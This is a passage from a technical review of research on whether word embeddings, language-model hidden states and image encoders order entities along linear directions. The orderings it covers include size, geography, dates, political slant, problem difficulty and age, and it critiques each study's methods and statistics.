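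A few extreme items could also inflate a correlation, for example if the vectors separated whales from mice but did not rank the animals in between. Grand and colleagues removed the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated items from each of the 32 significant pairs, and the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, removing a tenth of the items at each end cuts their standard deviation by about a third, and Thorndike's formula predicts a fall to 0.45. The narrower range alone would therefore cause a drop of about this size.

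The scales have to be built from words at both ends, because the median correlation was 0.06 with only the "large" words or only the "small" words. A single antonym line has a mean cosine of 0.533 with the rest of its own scale, but only 0.095 with other features' scales.

Grand and colleagues repeated the test with other models. The median correlation was 0.41 for FastText and 0.33 for word2vec, which also give each word one fixed vector. It was 0.26 for ELMo and 0.42 for BERT, language models that process whole sentences. The models that use context did no better than GloVe, at least along antonym lines.

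### Adjusting the scales with ratings

When the antonym direction fails to rank words correctly, another direction in the vectors may still do so. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) use human ratings to look for one. They fit a direction to the ratings of the training words, with a penalty for turning away from the antonym direction. They also include the antonyms as training words, giving one a rating below the bottom of the scale and the other a rating above the top.

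A direction fitted to ratings alone ordered only 54% of pairs correctly. This method could also fit scrambled ratings perfectly, as we would expect with about 50 words in 300 dimensions. The combined method raised accuracy on GloVe vectors from 64% to 80% and beat the plain antonym scale in all 50 category-feature pairs compared. The largest gains came where antonyms had failed; for the cost of US states, accuracy rose from 46% to 83%.

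These figures probably overstate how well the combined method performs. Erk and Apidianaki count pairs of one held-out word and one training word, as well as pairs of two held-out words. With 40 training words and 10 held-out ones, about nine in ten pairs are mixed. If the fitted scale closely reproduces the training ratings, guessing that every new word is average would order about three quarters of the mixed pairs correctly. The plain antonym scale doesn't have this advantage, since it isn't fitted to any ratings.

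Erk and Apidianaki also print the order of the held-out words for two examples, so we can calculate Spearman correlations with the human order. For 13 animals ranked by size, the correlation rises from 0.39 with the antonym scale to 0.82 with the combined one. For 21 items of clothing ranked by wealth, it falls from 0.74 to 0.55, even though the reported accuracy for this category and attribute rises from 62% to 82%. These are single splits with few words, but they suggest that the improvement is less uniform than it appears from the main accuracy figures.

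Because the ratings have a variance of 1, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's typical error was lower than this with GloVe (0.7), but higher with BERT (2.0) and RoBERTa, a related model (1.9). Ratings therefore help to find some orders in GloVe vectors that antonyms miss, but the evidence for the other two models is weak.

### Ranking countries, cities and people by recorded facts

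Using facts from a database avoids the problem of shared stereotypes. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) tried to predict the attributes of 260 countries and 1,645 cities in Freebase, a public database, from their 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors. They rescaled each numerical attribute to between 0 and 1 and fitted a logistic regression to 60% of the entities. The logistic function is increasing, so each attribute still has a single direction that ranks the entities.

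Their score is the median number of places between a held-out entity's predicted and correct positions in the full list, divided by the list's length, so lower is better. Averaged over all numerical attributes, it was 0.22 for countries and 0.25 for cities, compared with 0.35 for always predicting the mean. The results for countries varied widely.

| Attribute | Rank error from word vectors | Rank error when predicting the mean |
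|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numerical ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Founding date | 0.46 | 0.41 |

According to Gupta and colleagues, much of this depends on how much an attribute affects the way people write about a country. Texts about rich countries differ from texts about poor ones in many ways, whereas total GDP also depends on a country's size, which affects the vocabulary less. ISO codes roughly follow the alphabet, so they have almost no effect on ordinary text. Founding dates may have failed simply because Freebase listed them for only 61 of the countries.

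The 0.12 for calling codes does not show that word2vec represents them as a quantity. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 3 or 4 are European, so a probe that can tell a country's region from the vocabulary gets most of the order right. A probe for latitude could also be relying on region.

The errors also fit this explanation. The probe placed Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are. Yet it located cities well overall, and distances between its predicted positions correlated at 0.88 with real distances. The similarity of the raw vectors correlated with distance at only −0.45 (negative because nearby cities have more similar vectors). Much of the geographic information was detectable only after the probe had isolated the relevant directions.

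Results were much weaker on Jameel and Schockaert's 73 ranking problems, described earlier. The average Spearman correlation on held-out entities was 0.155 and 0.159 for the two versions of word2vec, and 0.254 for their own embeddings learned from Wikipedia text, which use the GloVe formula with an entity in place of the word i. Adding Wikidata's information about entity types and the relations between entities raised the correlation to 0.319.

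The test design probably accounts for part of the gap. The smallest problems had 30 entities, which leaves 18 for fitting the direction and 6 for scoring it. Each problem also covered only one narrow type of entity, which tends to restrict the range. The extremes of the rankings look better than the averages. The full model ranked China, India, the USA, the Soviet Union and Brazil as the five most populous countries. The bottom five were all tiny, although the model put Malta last and it has more people than the other four. By date of birth, the model placed both Plato and Ptolemy among the earliest five people, but it put Ptolemy before Plato, who was born about 500 years earlier.

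### The argument from co-occurrence

These results support Barenholtz's simpler explanation for orderings in language models, that word associations alone could produce them. Gupta and colleagues could order countries by latitude from static word vectors, so a similar ordering in a language model's hidden states isn't enough to show that the model has learned anything beyond word associations.

In the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Sebastian Ruder found it unsurprising that Gurnee and Tegmark could map locations from Llama-2, because much older models encode them too, and wanted researchers to use those models as baselines. In 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec did. Barenholtz calls their work the closest precedent. Gurnee and Tegmark object that this study used small models and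 only a few hundred cities, but they didn't test static vectors on their own much larger collection.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that such a probe could be using. For each of 15,923 common words, he measured how similar its GloVe vector is to each place name's vector, and correlated this similarity with the place's coordinates. The correlations reached 0.45. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to names of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". A weighted sum of many such associations can predict a place's position in degrees, although none of these words gives one by itself.

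People can accept these findings and still disagree about what they mean. Grand and colleagues conclude that word vectors contain detailed knowledge of the world, and that co-occurrence was enough to produce it. Barenholtz uses static vectors as an example of the "superficial statistics" that Gurnee and Tegmark contrast with a world model. If Grand and colleagues are right, a good ordering in a language model shows knowledge, but GloVe has some of the same knowledge. On either view, the ordering doesn't show that the language model has a different kind of representation from GloVe's.

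### Static vectors on 77,000 places and people

Barenholtz tested how well static word vectors predict the coordinates of places and the years of death of historical figures, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. When he averaged the vectors of the words in each name, R² on held-out entities was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding.

Averaging gives two towns called Springfield the same vector, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the entities that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are language models with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters.

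| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
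| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Much of the language models' advantage comes from identifying which entity a name refers to. On year of death, the entity vectors do better than Pythia, and their R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. On places, they match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice Pythia's. R² gives most weight to the largest errors, so Pythia must locate a typical place more accurately but make some very large errors.

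Larger language models locate more entities, and more accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark's largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for year of death. Language models also compute a hidden state for any name, whereas Wikipedia2Vec had vectors for only 89% of the places and 63% of the people. For places without a Wikipedia2Vec vector, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of about 0.70 for both coordinates, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for GloVe. The comparison with language models also favours the entity vectors, because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article in advance, while a language model has to identify the referent from the name alone.

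Greater accuracy could still come from richer word associations. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison can't show whether it comes from these or from a different kind of representation, and presents the entity vectors only as proof that fixed associations can produce most of the probe's performance. Ordering places within a country is a harder test, because they share much of their vocabulary. After subtracting each country's average, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.07 for GloVe, 0.25 for the entity vectors and 0.36 for Llama-2-7B, the largest model Barenholtz tested.

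## Orderings inside language models

A language model's embedding of a name changes from layer to layer, unlike a static word vector. So researchers can also ask where in the network an order appears, and how it depends on the model's size and the surrounding text.

### Six collections of places and dates

Much of the later work builds on a study Gurnee and Tegmark presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They assembled three datasets of places and three of dated people, works and headlines. They ran every name through three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion). At each layer, they fitted a separate ridge probe to the hidden state at the name's last token. The table gives R² on held-out entities for the Llama-2 probes 60% of the way through the layers.

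| Collection | Entities | Linear probe, 7B | Linear probe, 70B | Nonlinear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
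| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe is a small network with 256 hidden units. For the 70B model it adds at most 0.015 to the linear probe's score, and on three collections it does worse. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. But the nonlinear probe's score is not a reliable upper limit on what can be decoded. On headlines with the 7B model it scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564, even though a network of this kind can reproduce any linear probe. It must have overfitted, so a better-trained network might still find something that a linear probe misses.

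The scores can't be compared as measures of precision, because the collections cover very different ranges. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, while the headlines appeared in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020. If the headlines are spread evenly, their R² of 0.564 means a typical error of about two years. The historical figures have a higher R² with the same model, but the median error was 95 years when Barenholtz reran that analysis.

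Some of the place names also make the task easier because they include a state or province, which is a good part of the answer. About a quarter of the names in the world collection originally ended with one, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front ("Iowa's Dallas County") so that the last token wouldn't be the name of a state, but the model still reads "Iowa" first.

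### Layers, model size and prompts

In all six collections, R² rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. This fits other research on how language models recall facts, which found that early and middle layers add information about a person or place to the hidden state, typically at the last token of the name.

Gurnee and Tegmark started at layer 1, so their curves don't include the starting vectors, but Barenholtz measured those too. In Llama-2-7B, the starting vector of a name's last token gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, presumably because a fragment such as "shire" narrows down the region alone. Averaging the starting vectors of all the name's tokens raises the scores only to 0.53 and 0.60, while layer 24 of 32 reaches 0.88 on both. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the layers' computation, and little from combining the tokens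 in one vector. Combining them matters more for year of death, where the last token's starting vector gives 0.31, the average gives 0.52 and layer 24 gives 0.78.

Larger models do better on every collection. But the Llama models also outperform the Pythia models by a wide margin. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The effects of model size and amount of training text are hard to separate in this comparison.

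Gurnee and Tegmark also put various texts before the names. Asking for the fact ("What is the latitude and longitude of…") made little or no difference, and neither did a hint that the place was in New York. They point out that the text after a place name could ask about anything to do with the place, so representing many facts about it in advance helps a model predict the next token. Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores, probably because the tokenizer then splits them into unfamiliar pieces. Ten random tokens before the name lowered them more, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. The random tokens differed for each name, so they may have added variation to the hidden states that was unrelated to the place. A rank axis is therefore best built with all the entities in the same clean context.

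### Order before exact values

A probe on the 70B model has 8,192 weights for each attribute. To find out how few weights a probe needs, Gurnee and Tegmark projected the hidden states onto their largest principal components and fitted probes to the projections. As they added components, the Spearman correlation on held-out entities rose much faster than R².

They conclude that the model explicitly represents space and time, because the order is already visible in the top dozen components, which capture only features that account for a lot of the variance. On this view, the probe needs the remaining components to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years. Suppose the leading components held a timeline on which the ancient centuries were squeezed together. Sorting people along it would give the right order, but multiplying their scores by a constant would not give the right years.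 Further components could correct the spacing, much as the second coordinate helped to predict population for the five towns on a parabola.

However, part of the gap comes from how the two measures are calculated. For a well-fitted linear probe, R² is roughly the square of the Pearson correlation between predictions and true values, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an R² of about 0.36, and 0.9 to about 0.81. A Spearman curve will therefore usually run above an R² curve early on, even if the model's timeline is evenly spaced. Comparing R² with the square of the Spearman correlation would be fairer, and only a gap that remained after squaring would suggest that the model represents the order correctly but not the spacing.

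Using only 300 of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, Barenholtz's probes scored 0.86 for predicting latitude and 0.87 for longitude, almost as high as with all the dimensions.

### Six properties from Wikidata

Heinzerling and Inui covered a wider range of attributes. They chose six numeric properties that are common in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 1,000 well-known entities for each. They asked each model for these values ("In what year was Nina Foch born?") and used partial least squares to predict its answer from the hidden state at the last token of the name. The table gives the best R² for four models and the number of components used for the Llama 2 13B result.

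| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B | Components for best R² (13B) | Components for 95% of it (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 5 | 4 |
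| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 3 | 2 |

Birth year ranks first and elevation last in all four models, so the differences between properties are not specific to one model. Across the models, two to six components reach 95% of the best R², and two or three reach 80%.

Heinzerling and Inui warn that six dimensions may not be as few as it sounds, because hidden states don't fill the full 5,120-dimensional space. Estimates for other language models put the number of dimensions they use at about 10 to 70. If Llama 2 used only ten, any information about latitude would have to lie in a ten-dimensional subspace.

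The low score for elevation is hard to interpret because the target is the model's answer, not the true height. The prompt was "How high is Highland Park?", and the sample also included an island (Gozo) and a whole region of Belarus, for which "how high" has no obvious answer. The model's replies to such questions may be close to guesses, which no probe can predict well. Fitting the same hidden states to recorded elevations would show whether they lack the information or only the answers are poor.

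The population score may be misleadingly high for a different reason. The sample ranges from Plön in Germany, with 8,914 people, to the Indian state of Tripura, with 3.7 million. If the regression used raw populations, as the formula for R² suggests, the largest places dominate the score, as they did in the earlier six-town example.

### Political position

Later studies have looked for orderings that standard reference works don't list. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) ranked 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, from liberal to conservative. As ground truth, they used DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes. For each politician, they prompted a model to write a statement in that person's name, ending the prompt with "In 2019,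 [name] said that".

They fitted probes to the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. When they fitted the probes on half of the politicians and scored them on the other half, the best head reached a Spearman correlation of 0.854. The best heads in Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b reached 0.846 and 0.861. Nonlinear probes were about as good, with correlations of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872 for the three models in the same order. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.86 and 0.89.

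Party membership accounts for much of the 0.854 correlation. The two parties were close to equal in number, and their DW-NOMINATE scores hardly overlap in recent Congresses. An axis that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with those scores. To reach 0.854, it would also need a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. So the heads seem to order politicians within parties, but much less accurately than they order politicians overall.

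The probes fitted to politicians also ranked news outlets by political slant, with a correlation of 0.80, when Kim and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7b-chat to write as those outlets.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate Republican from Democratic tweets in a set of 190,491 by members of Congress. This tests a two-way split rather than a ranking. The results by layer resemble Gurnee and Tegmark's. Given one random tweet from each party, a probe on one of the first five layers orders the pair correctly 53% to 70% of the time. The figure passes 92% by layer 14 and ends at 94.5%. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right about only 64.4% of the tweets, but this measure is harsher because it gives no credit for being unsure about a tweet with no political content.

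At layer 18, the difference between the two parties' average hidden states ordered only 71.5% of pairs correctly. The probe that reached 94.5% is also a single direction, and regression probably found this better direction by correcting for other differences between the tweets. The lower score therefore doesn't establish Tam's suggestion that partisanship must take up several dimensions.

### How hard a problem is

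Difficulty is a useful test because a maths problem doesn't usually state how difficult it is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to 60 open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. They used 500 problems from each of three sources and took the hidden states after the model had read each problem but before it began to answer.

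For problems from American school maths contests, the best probe had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the true difficulty, which came from the results of human contestants. The correlation was 0.81 for programming contests and 0.58 for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. These are the best results over many layers and token positions, but with 500 problems, correlations that arise by chance have a spread of only about 0.04, so choosing the best result can't explain much of a score like 0.88.

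The difficulty labels for GSM8K came from language models' results, and Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But grade-school problems also cover a narrower range of difficulty than contest problems, which alone would lower the correlation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoids this confound by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same hidden states. Human difficulty was still easier to predict than the model's own success rate, and probes for both did better than baselines that used only word counts or problem length.

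The same study varied how long GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned before answering. The longer it reasoned, the worse the probe predicted its success. One likely cause is that the probe reads the hidden state before the reasoning starts, when the outcome still depends on what the model will write. Success rates may also cluster near the top as the model improves, which would leave smaller differences to rank.

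Long or unfamiliar-looking problems tend to be harder, so a probe for difficulty might only detect length or topic. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the probe's predictions still correlated with difficulty after controlling for both. The model's uncertainty about its first token predicted difficulty much less well than the hidden state did.

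Larger models encode difficulty a little better. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the formula

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α),

where ρ is a model's best Spearman correlation, N its number of parameters and C a constant. For contest maths α was 0.045, which means that a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect ranking. For programming the figure is 14%, and for GSM8K under 5%. The points scatter widely around these curves (model size explains 40% of the variation for contest maths and 12% for GSM8K), so the choice of model family probably matters as much as size.

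Probes for a related attribute, language learners' proficiency, gave less stable results. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes fitted to one collection of learners' texts failed on others. The best probe generally improved with the size of the Qwen model, but when results were averaged over all layers, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one, apparently because ordinary linear regression did unusually badly on the larger model.

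### Objects in a described scene

The attributes so far are facts that a model could have learned in training, but it can only learn where a cup stands in an invented scene from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters short descriptions of scenes, such as a cup above a table with a book to the cup's left. The descriptions used 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

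Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is not very surprising when the sentence contains the word "above". The directions they found are more informative. If the model had a vertical axis, the direction for "below" would be the reverse of the one for "above". At layer 24, the directions for left and right were within 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but above and below were off by 63 degrees. In front and behind were off by 84 degrees, which made them almost unrelated. After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the space to a few principal components, all three pairs were within about 12 degrees of being opposites, so the opposition exists in a small subspace.

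They also grouped the hidden states of the objects themselves and found that 77.5% fell into a cluster dominated by their own position. These results don't yet show an ordering, because the labels are relations, not distances. Testing for a ranking would mean describing a row of objects two at a time and checking whether one direction puts the whole row in order.

### Ordering whole texts from the outside

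All of these studies require access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't release for their closed models. Many of these companies sell access to embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used such models from OpenAI, Google and others. They took a few of the earliest texts and a few of the latest, subtracted one group's average embedding from the other's, and ranked all the texts by their cosine similarity to the difference.

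They tried this on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and on newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, and got a fairly accurate chronological order. For the news articles, they also drew the starting examples at random. In one version, they sorted these by date before splitting them into an early and a late group, to test whether the direction of time runs through the whole period or only separates its two ends. In another, they split them without regard to date, which should give correlations near zero.

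A speech contains far more evidence of its date than a name does, since it mentions wars, laws and sometimes the year. Speeches close in date also tend to come from the same president. Feuerstein and colleagues repeated the test within each party, which controls for party but not for each speaker's style. Their results are therefore better evidence for a quick way of sorting documents than for a timeline inside the model.

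### Why some attributes are easier to read

A model may encode a value well because its training text states that value often. Merullo and colleagues offer some support for this explanation, having found that a linear map tends to connect two names better when the names occur together more often. They could follow the OLMo models through training because the developers released the training text and intermediate versions of the models. The link didn't depend on the stage of training, so a relation whose names occurred together often enough very likely had a good linear map even early in training.

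Birth years fit this pattern, since a biography usually gives the year in its first line, but several other results don't. Ordinary prose rarely states a town's latitude, yet probes predict latitude about as well as year of death. Hardly any text gives a politician's DW-NOMINATE score, and contest problems come without ratings. As described earlier, Buckmann and colleagues estimated a county's share of overdue mortgages more accurately from the model's hidden states than from its answers.

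These attributes all affect the surrounding words, which is also how Gupta and colleagues explained their results for static word vectors. Political position, for example, goes with causes and slogans. Elevation affects the surrounding words much less. Demmin and Cottbus, two towns in eastern Germany from Heinzerling and Inui's sample, lie at 8 and 76 metres, and it is hard to think of a word that this difference would make more common in texts about one than the other. The same problem arises for places within New York City.

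This second explanation accounts for more of the evidence, but that evidence comes from studies that differ in their entities, labels and scores. Elevation may also rank last because of badly posed questions. A cleaner test would use the same towns for every attribute, with true values as labels and Spearman correlation as the score. Researchers could run it on a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, then count how often each town's elevation, population or latitude is given in that text and check whether the probe's errors shrink as the count rises.

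## Orderings in image embeddings

A photograph of a face usually shows roughly how old the person is, whereas text about a town may contain almost no information about its elevation. Researchers can therefore ask whether an image encoder keeps a visible quantity, such as age, in its embedding space, and whether that quantity varies along a straight line there.

People ranked pictures with learned scores long before current encoders existed. Sonthalia and colleagues cite *Relative Attributes*, a 2011 paper by Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman, as early work. The paper replaced yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" with comparisons (one person smiles more than another) and learned a ranking function for each attribute, much like the ranking support vector machine described earlier. Parikh and Grauman used hand-designed image features, while Sonthalia and colleagues test whether embeddings from networks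 trained for other purposes already contain the order.

### Seven encoders and nine collections

In their main experiment, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Sonthalia and colleagues used four encoders trained on images without captions (ResNet50, ViT-B/32, ConvNeXtV2 and DINOv2) and three CLIP encoders. The embeddings have between 512 and 2,048 coordinates. The nine collections cover age, crowd size, beauty or image quality, the decade of a photograph, and the head's *pitch* (nodding up or down), *yaw* (turning left or right) and *roll* (tilting towards a shoulder).

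For each encoder and attribute, they fitted a linear regression to the frozen embeddings of the training images and scored the resulting rank axis on test images. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the seven encoders, alongside the three reference points explained earlier.

| Attribute (collection) | Untrained encoder | Rank axis | Nonlinear probe | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
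| Age (Adience) | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.199 | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.120 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Pitch (BIWI Kinect) | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Yaw (BIWI Kinect) | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Roll (BIWI Kinect) | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |
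| Beauty (AVA) | 0.156 | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.435 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| Decade (Historical Color Images) | 0.324 | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.722 |

On Adience, the nonlinear probe beats the rank axis by only 0.017, so a single direction captures nearly all the age ordering that a small network can recover from the embeddings. Fine-tuning adds little more, which means the frozen embeddings already contain most of what these encoders could learn about age from the photographs.

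For yaw, by contrast, the nonlinear probe scores 0.163 higher than the rank axis, so the embeddings encode some of the information nonlinearly. Retraining the encoder adds another 0.370. As with roll, most frozen embeddings therefore lose or obscure much of the yaw information in the photographs.

The rank axes for UTKFace and KonIQ-10k score almost the same (0.766 and 0.761), but training the encoder adds 0.567 to the first score and only 0.326 to the second. KonIQ-10k's ratings reflect distortions such as blur, which affect simple patterns that an untrained network partly preserves.

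Averages over seven encoders can also hide large differences between them. For pitch, the rank axis and the nonlinear probe average nearly the same (0.803 and 0.811). But with DINOv2, the rank axis scores 0.716 and the nonlinear probe 0.986, while fine-tuning reaches 0.979. DINOv2's frozen embeddings therefore contain nearly all the information about pitch, but the rank axis misses much of it. With ViT-B/32, the nonlinear probe does worse than the rank axis (0.505 against 0.673), probably because it overfitted the 18 videos that weren't held out for testing. In the average, this loss nearly cancels the gain for DINOv2.

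A direction can rank images well but still estimate the attribute's value poorly. With CLIP ConvNeXt embeddings, linear regression ranks ShanghaiTech-B's street scenes by crowd size with a rank correlation of 0.89, but its counts are off by 34.7 people on average, compared with 6.6 for CLIP-EBC, a specialised crowd counter. The difference is small for age, where the same kind of regression is off by 4.25 years on UTKFace, compared with 3.83 for the best specialised system that Sonthalia and colleagues list.

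### CLIP and image-only encoders

Two of the CLIP encoders have close counterparts among the image-only ones, which allows a comparison between similar architectures with different training.

| Attribute (collection) | ResNet50 | CLIP ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.723 | 0.898 | 0.828 | 0.924 | 0.853 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.788 |
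| Beauty (AVA) | 0.589 | 0.700 | 0.609 | 0.710 | 0.566 |
| Decade | 0.600 | 0.780 | 0.592 | 0.770 | 0.571 |
| Pitch | 0.663 | 0.860 | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.716 |
| Yaw | 0.624 | 0.120 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.804 |
| Roll | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.512 |

The CLIP versions do better on everything except yaw and roll, though only slightly better on crowds. Training on captions is a plausible reason. A caption may mention an old man or a street in the 1950s, so encoding age and period helps a model match pictures with captions. But CLIP models also learn from different and usually far larger sets of pictures, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

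*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues, 2026) observes that CLIP-type embeddings mainly express a dominant feature, such as the main object, and suppress attributes such as camera angle. This fits CLIP's near-zero scores on head roll (sideways tilt), which captions rarely describe, but not its high scores on pitch (nodding), which captions seldom mention either.

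DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, ranks first of the seven encoders on the head-pose angles yaw and roll, but last on every collection for crowd size, beauty, image quality and decade. Its input images are 518 pixels wide, against 224 for most of the others, which may help with fine angles. Resolution can't be the main reason, though, because the CLIP ConvNeXt encoder takes images 320 pixels wide and still scores only 0.06 on roll. All the head-pose scores come from six test videos, so small differences between encoders mean little.

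### Does variety in the training data explain the differences?

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the more an attribute varies in an encoder's training data, the better the encoder ranks images by it. They didn't measure this variation, but their scores provide some indirect evidence.

Yaw is a problem for this hypothesis. Ordinary photographs show people from the front, at an angle and in profile, so yaw probably varies at least as much as pitch, but the average rank axis scores 0.434 on yaw and 0.803 on pitch. Untrained encoders already show most of this gap, scoring 0.078 on yaw and 0.405 on pitch. Training raises the two scores by similar amounts (0.356 and 0.398). Subtracting correlations is crude, but it suggests that pitch is easier mainly because of the architecture and the test pictures.

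Training raises the score for roll by only 0.067. This fits the hypothesis better, since people in photographs seldom tilt their heads far. But roll's narrower range in the test data could also explain much of the gap between the yaw and roll scores. Roll runs from −45 to 45 degrees in this collection, and yaw from −75 to 75. If the standard deviations differ in the same proportion, then by Thorndike's formula an axis scoring 0.434 over the wider range would score about 0.28 over the narrower one, not far above roll's 0.218.

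Another possible cause is that some encoders give a picture and its mirror image similar embeddings. Mirroring a photograph turns a left-facing head into a right-facing one and reverses its tilt but leaves pitch unchanged, so such an encoder would lose the order for yaw and roll and keep it for pitch. Researchers often train image encoders on randomly mirrored pictures, which encourages similar embeddings, and most captions fit a picture and its mirror image equally well. DINOv2's 0.804 shows that the loss isn't inevitable.

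The mirroring explanation would be easy to test on the stored embeddings. If it is right, an axis fitted to how far a head is turned, regardless of side, should score much better than one fitted to the signed angle. Testing the variety hypothesis takes more work because it requires training the same encoder on sets of pictures that differ only in how much one attribute varies.

### Axes from text alone

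CLIP's text-only axes perform worse than axes fitted to labelled images, and the gap varies by attribute. The table gives Sonthalia and colleagues' best results for a single prompt and for the difference between two opposite prompts, alongside results from regression on labelled images. All results are averages over the three CLIP encoders.

| Attribute (collection) | One prompt | Two opposite prompts | Labelled images |
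|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.917 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.577 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.867 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.880 |
| Pitch | 0.520 | 0.617 | 0.887 |
| Yaw | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.307 |
| Beauty (AVA) | 0.367 | 0.410 | 0.720 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.103 | 0.547 | 0.817 |
| Decade | 0.190 | 0.449 | 0.790 |

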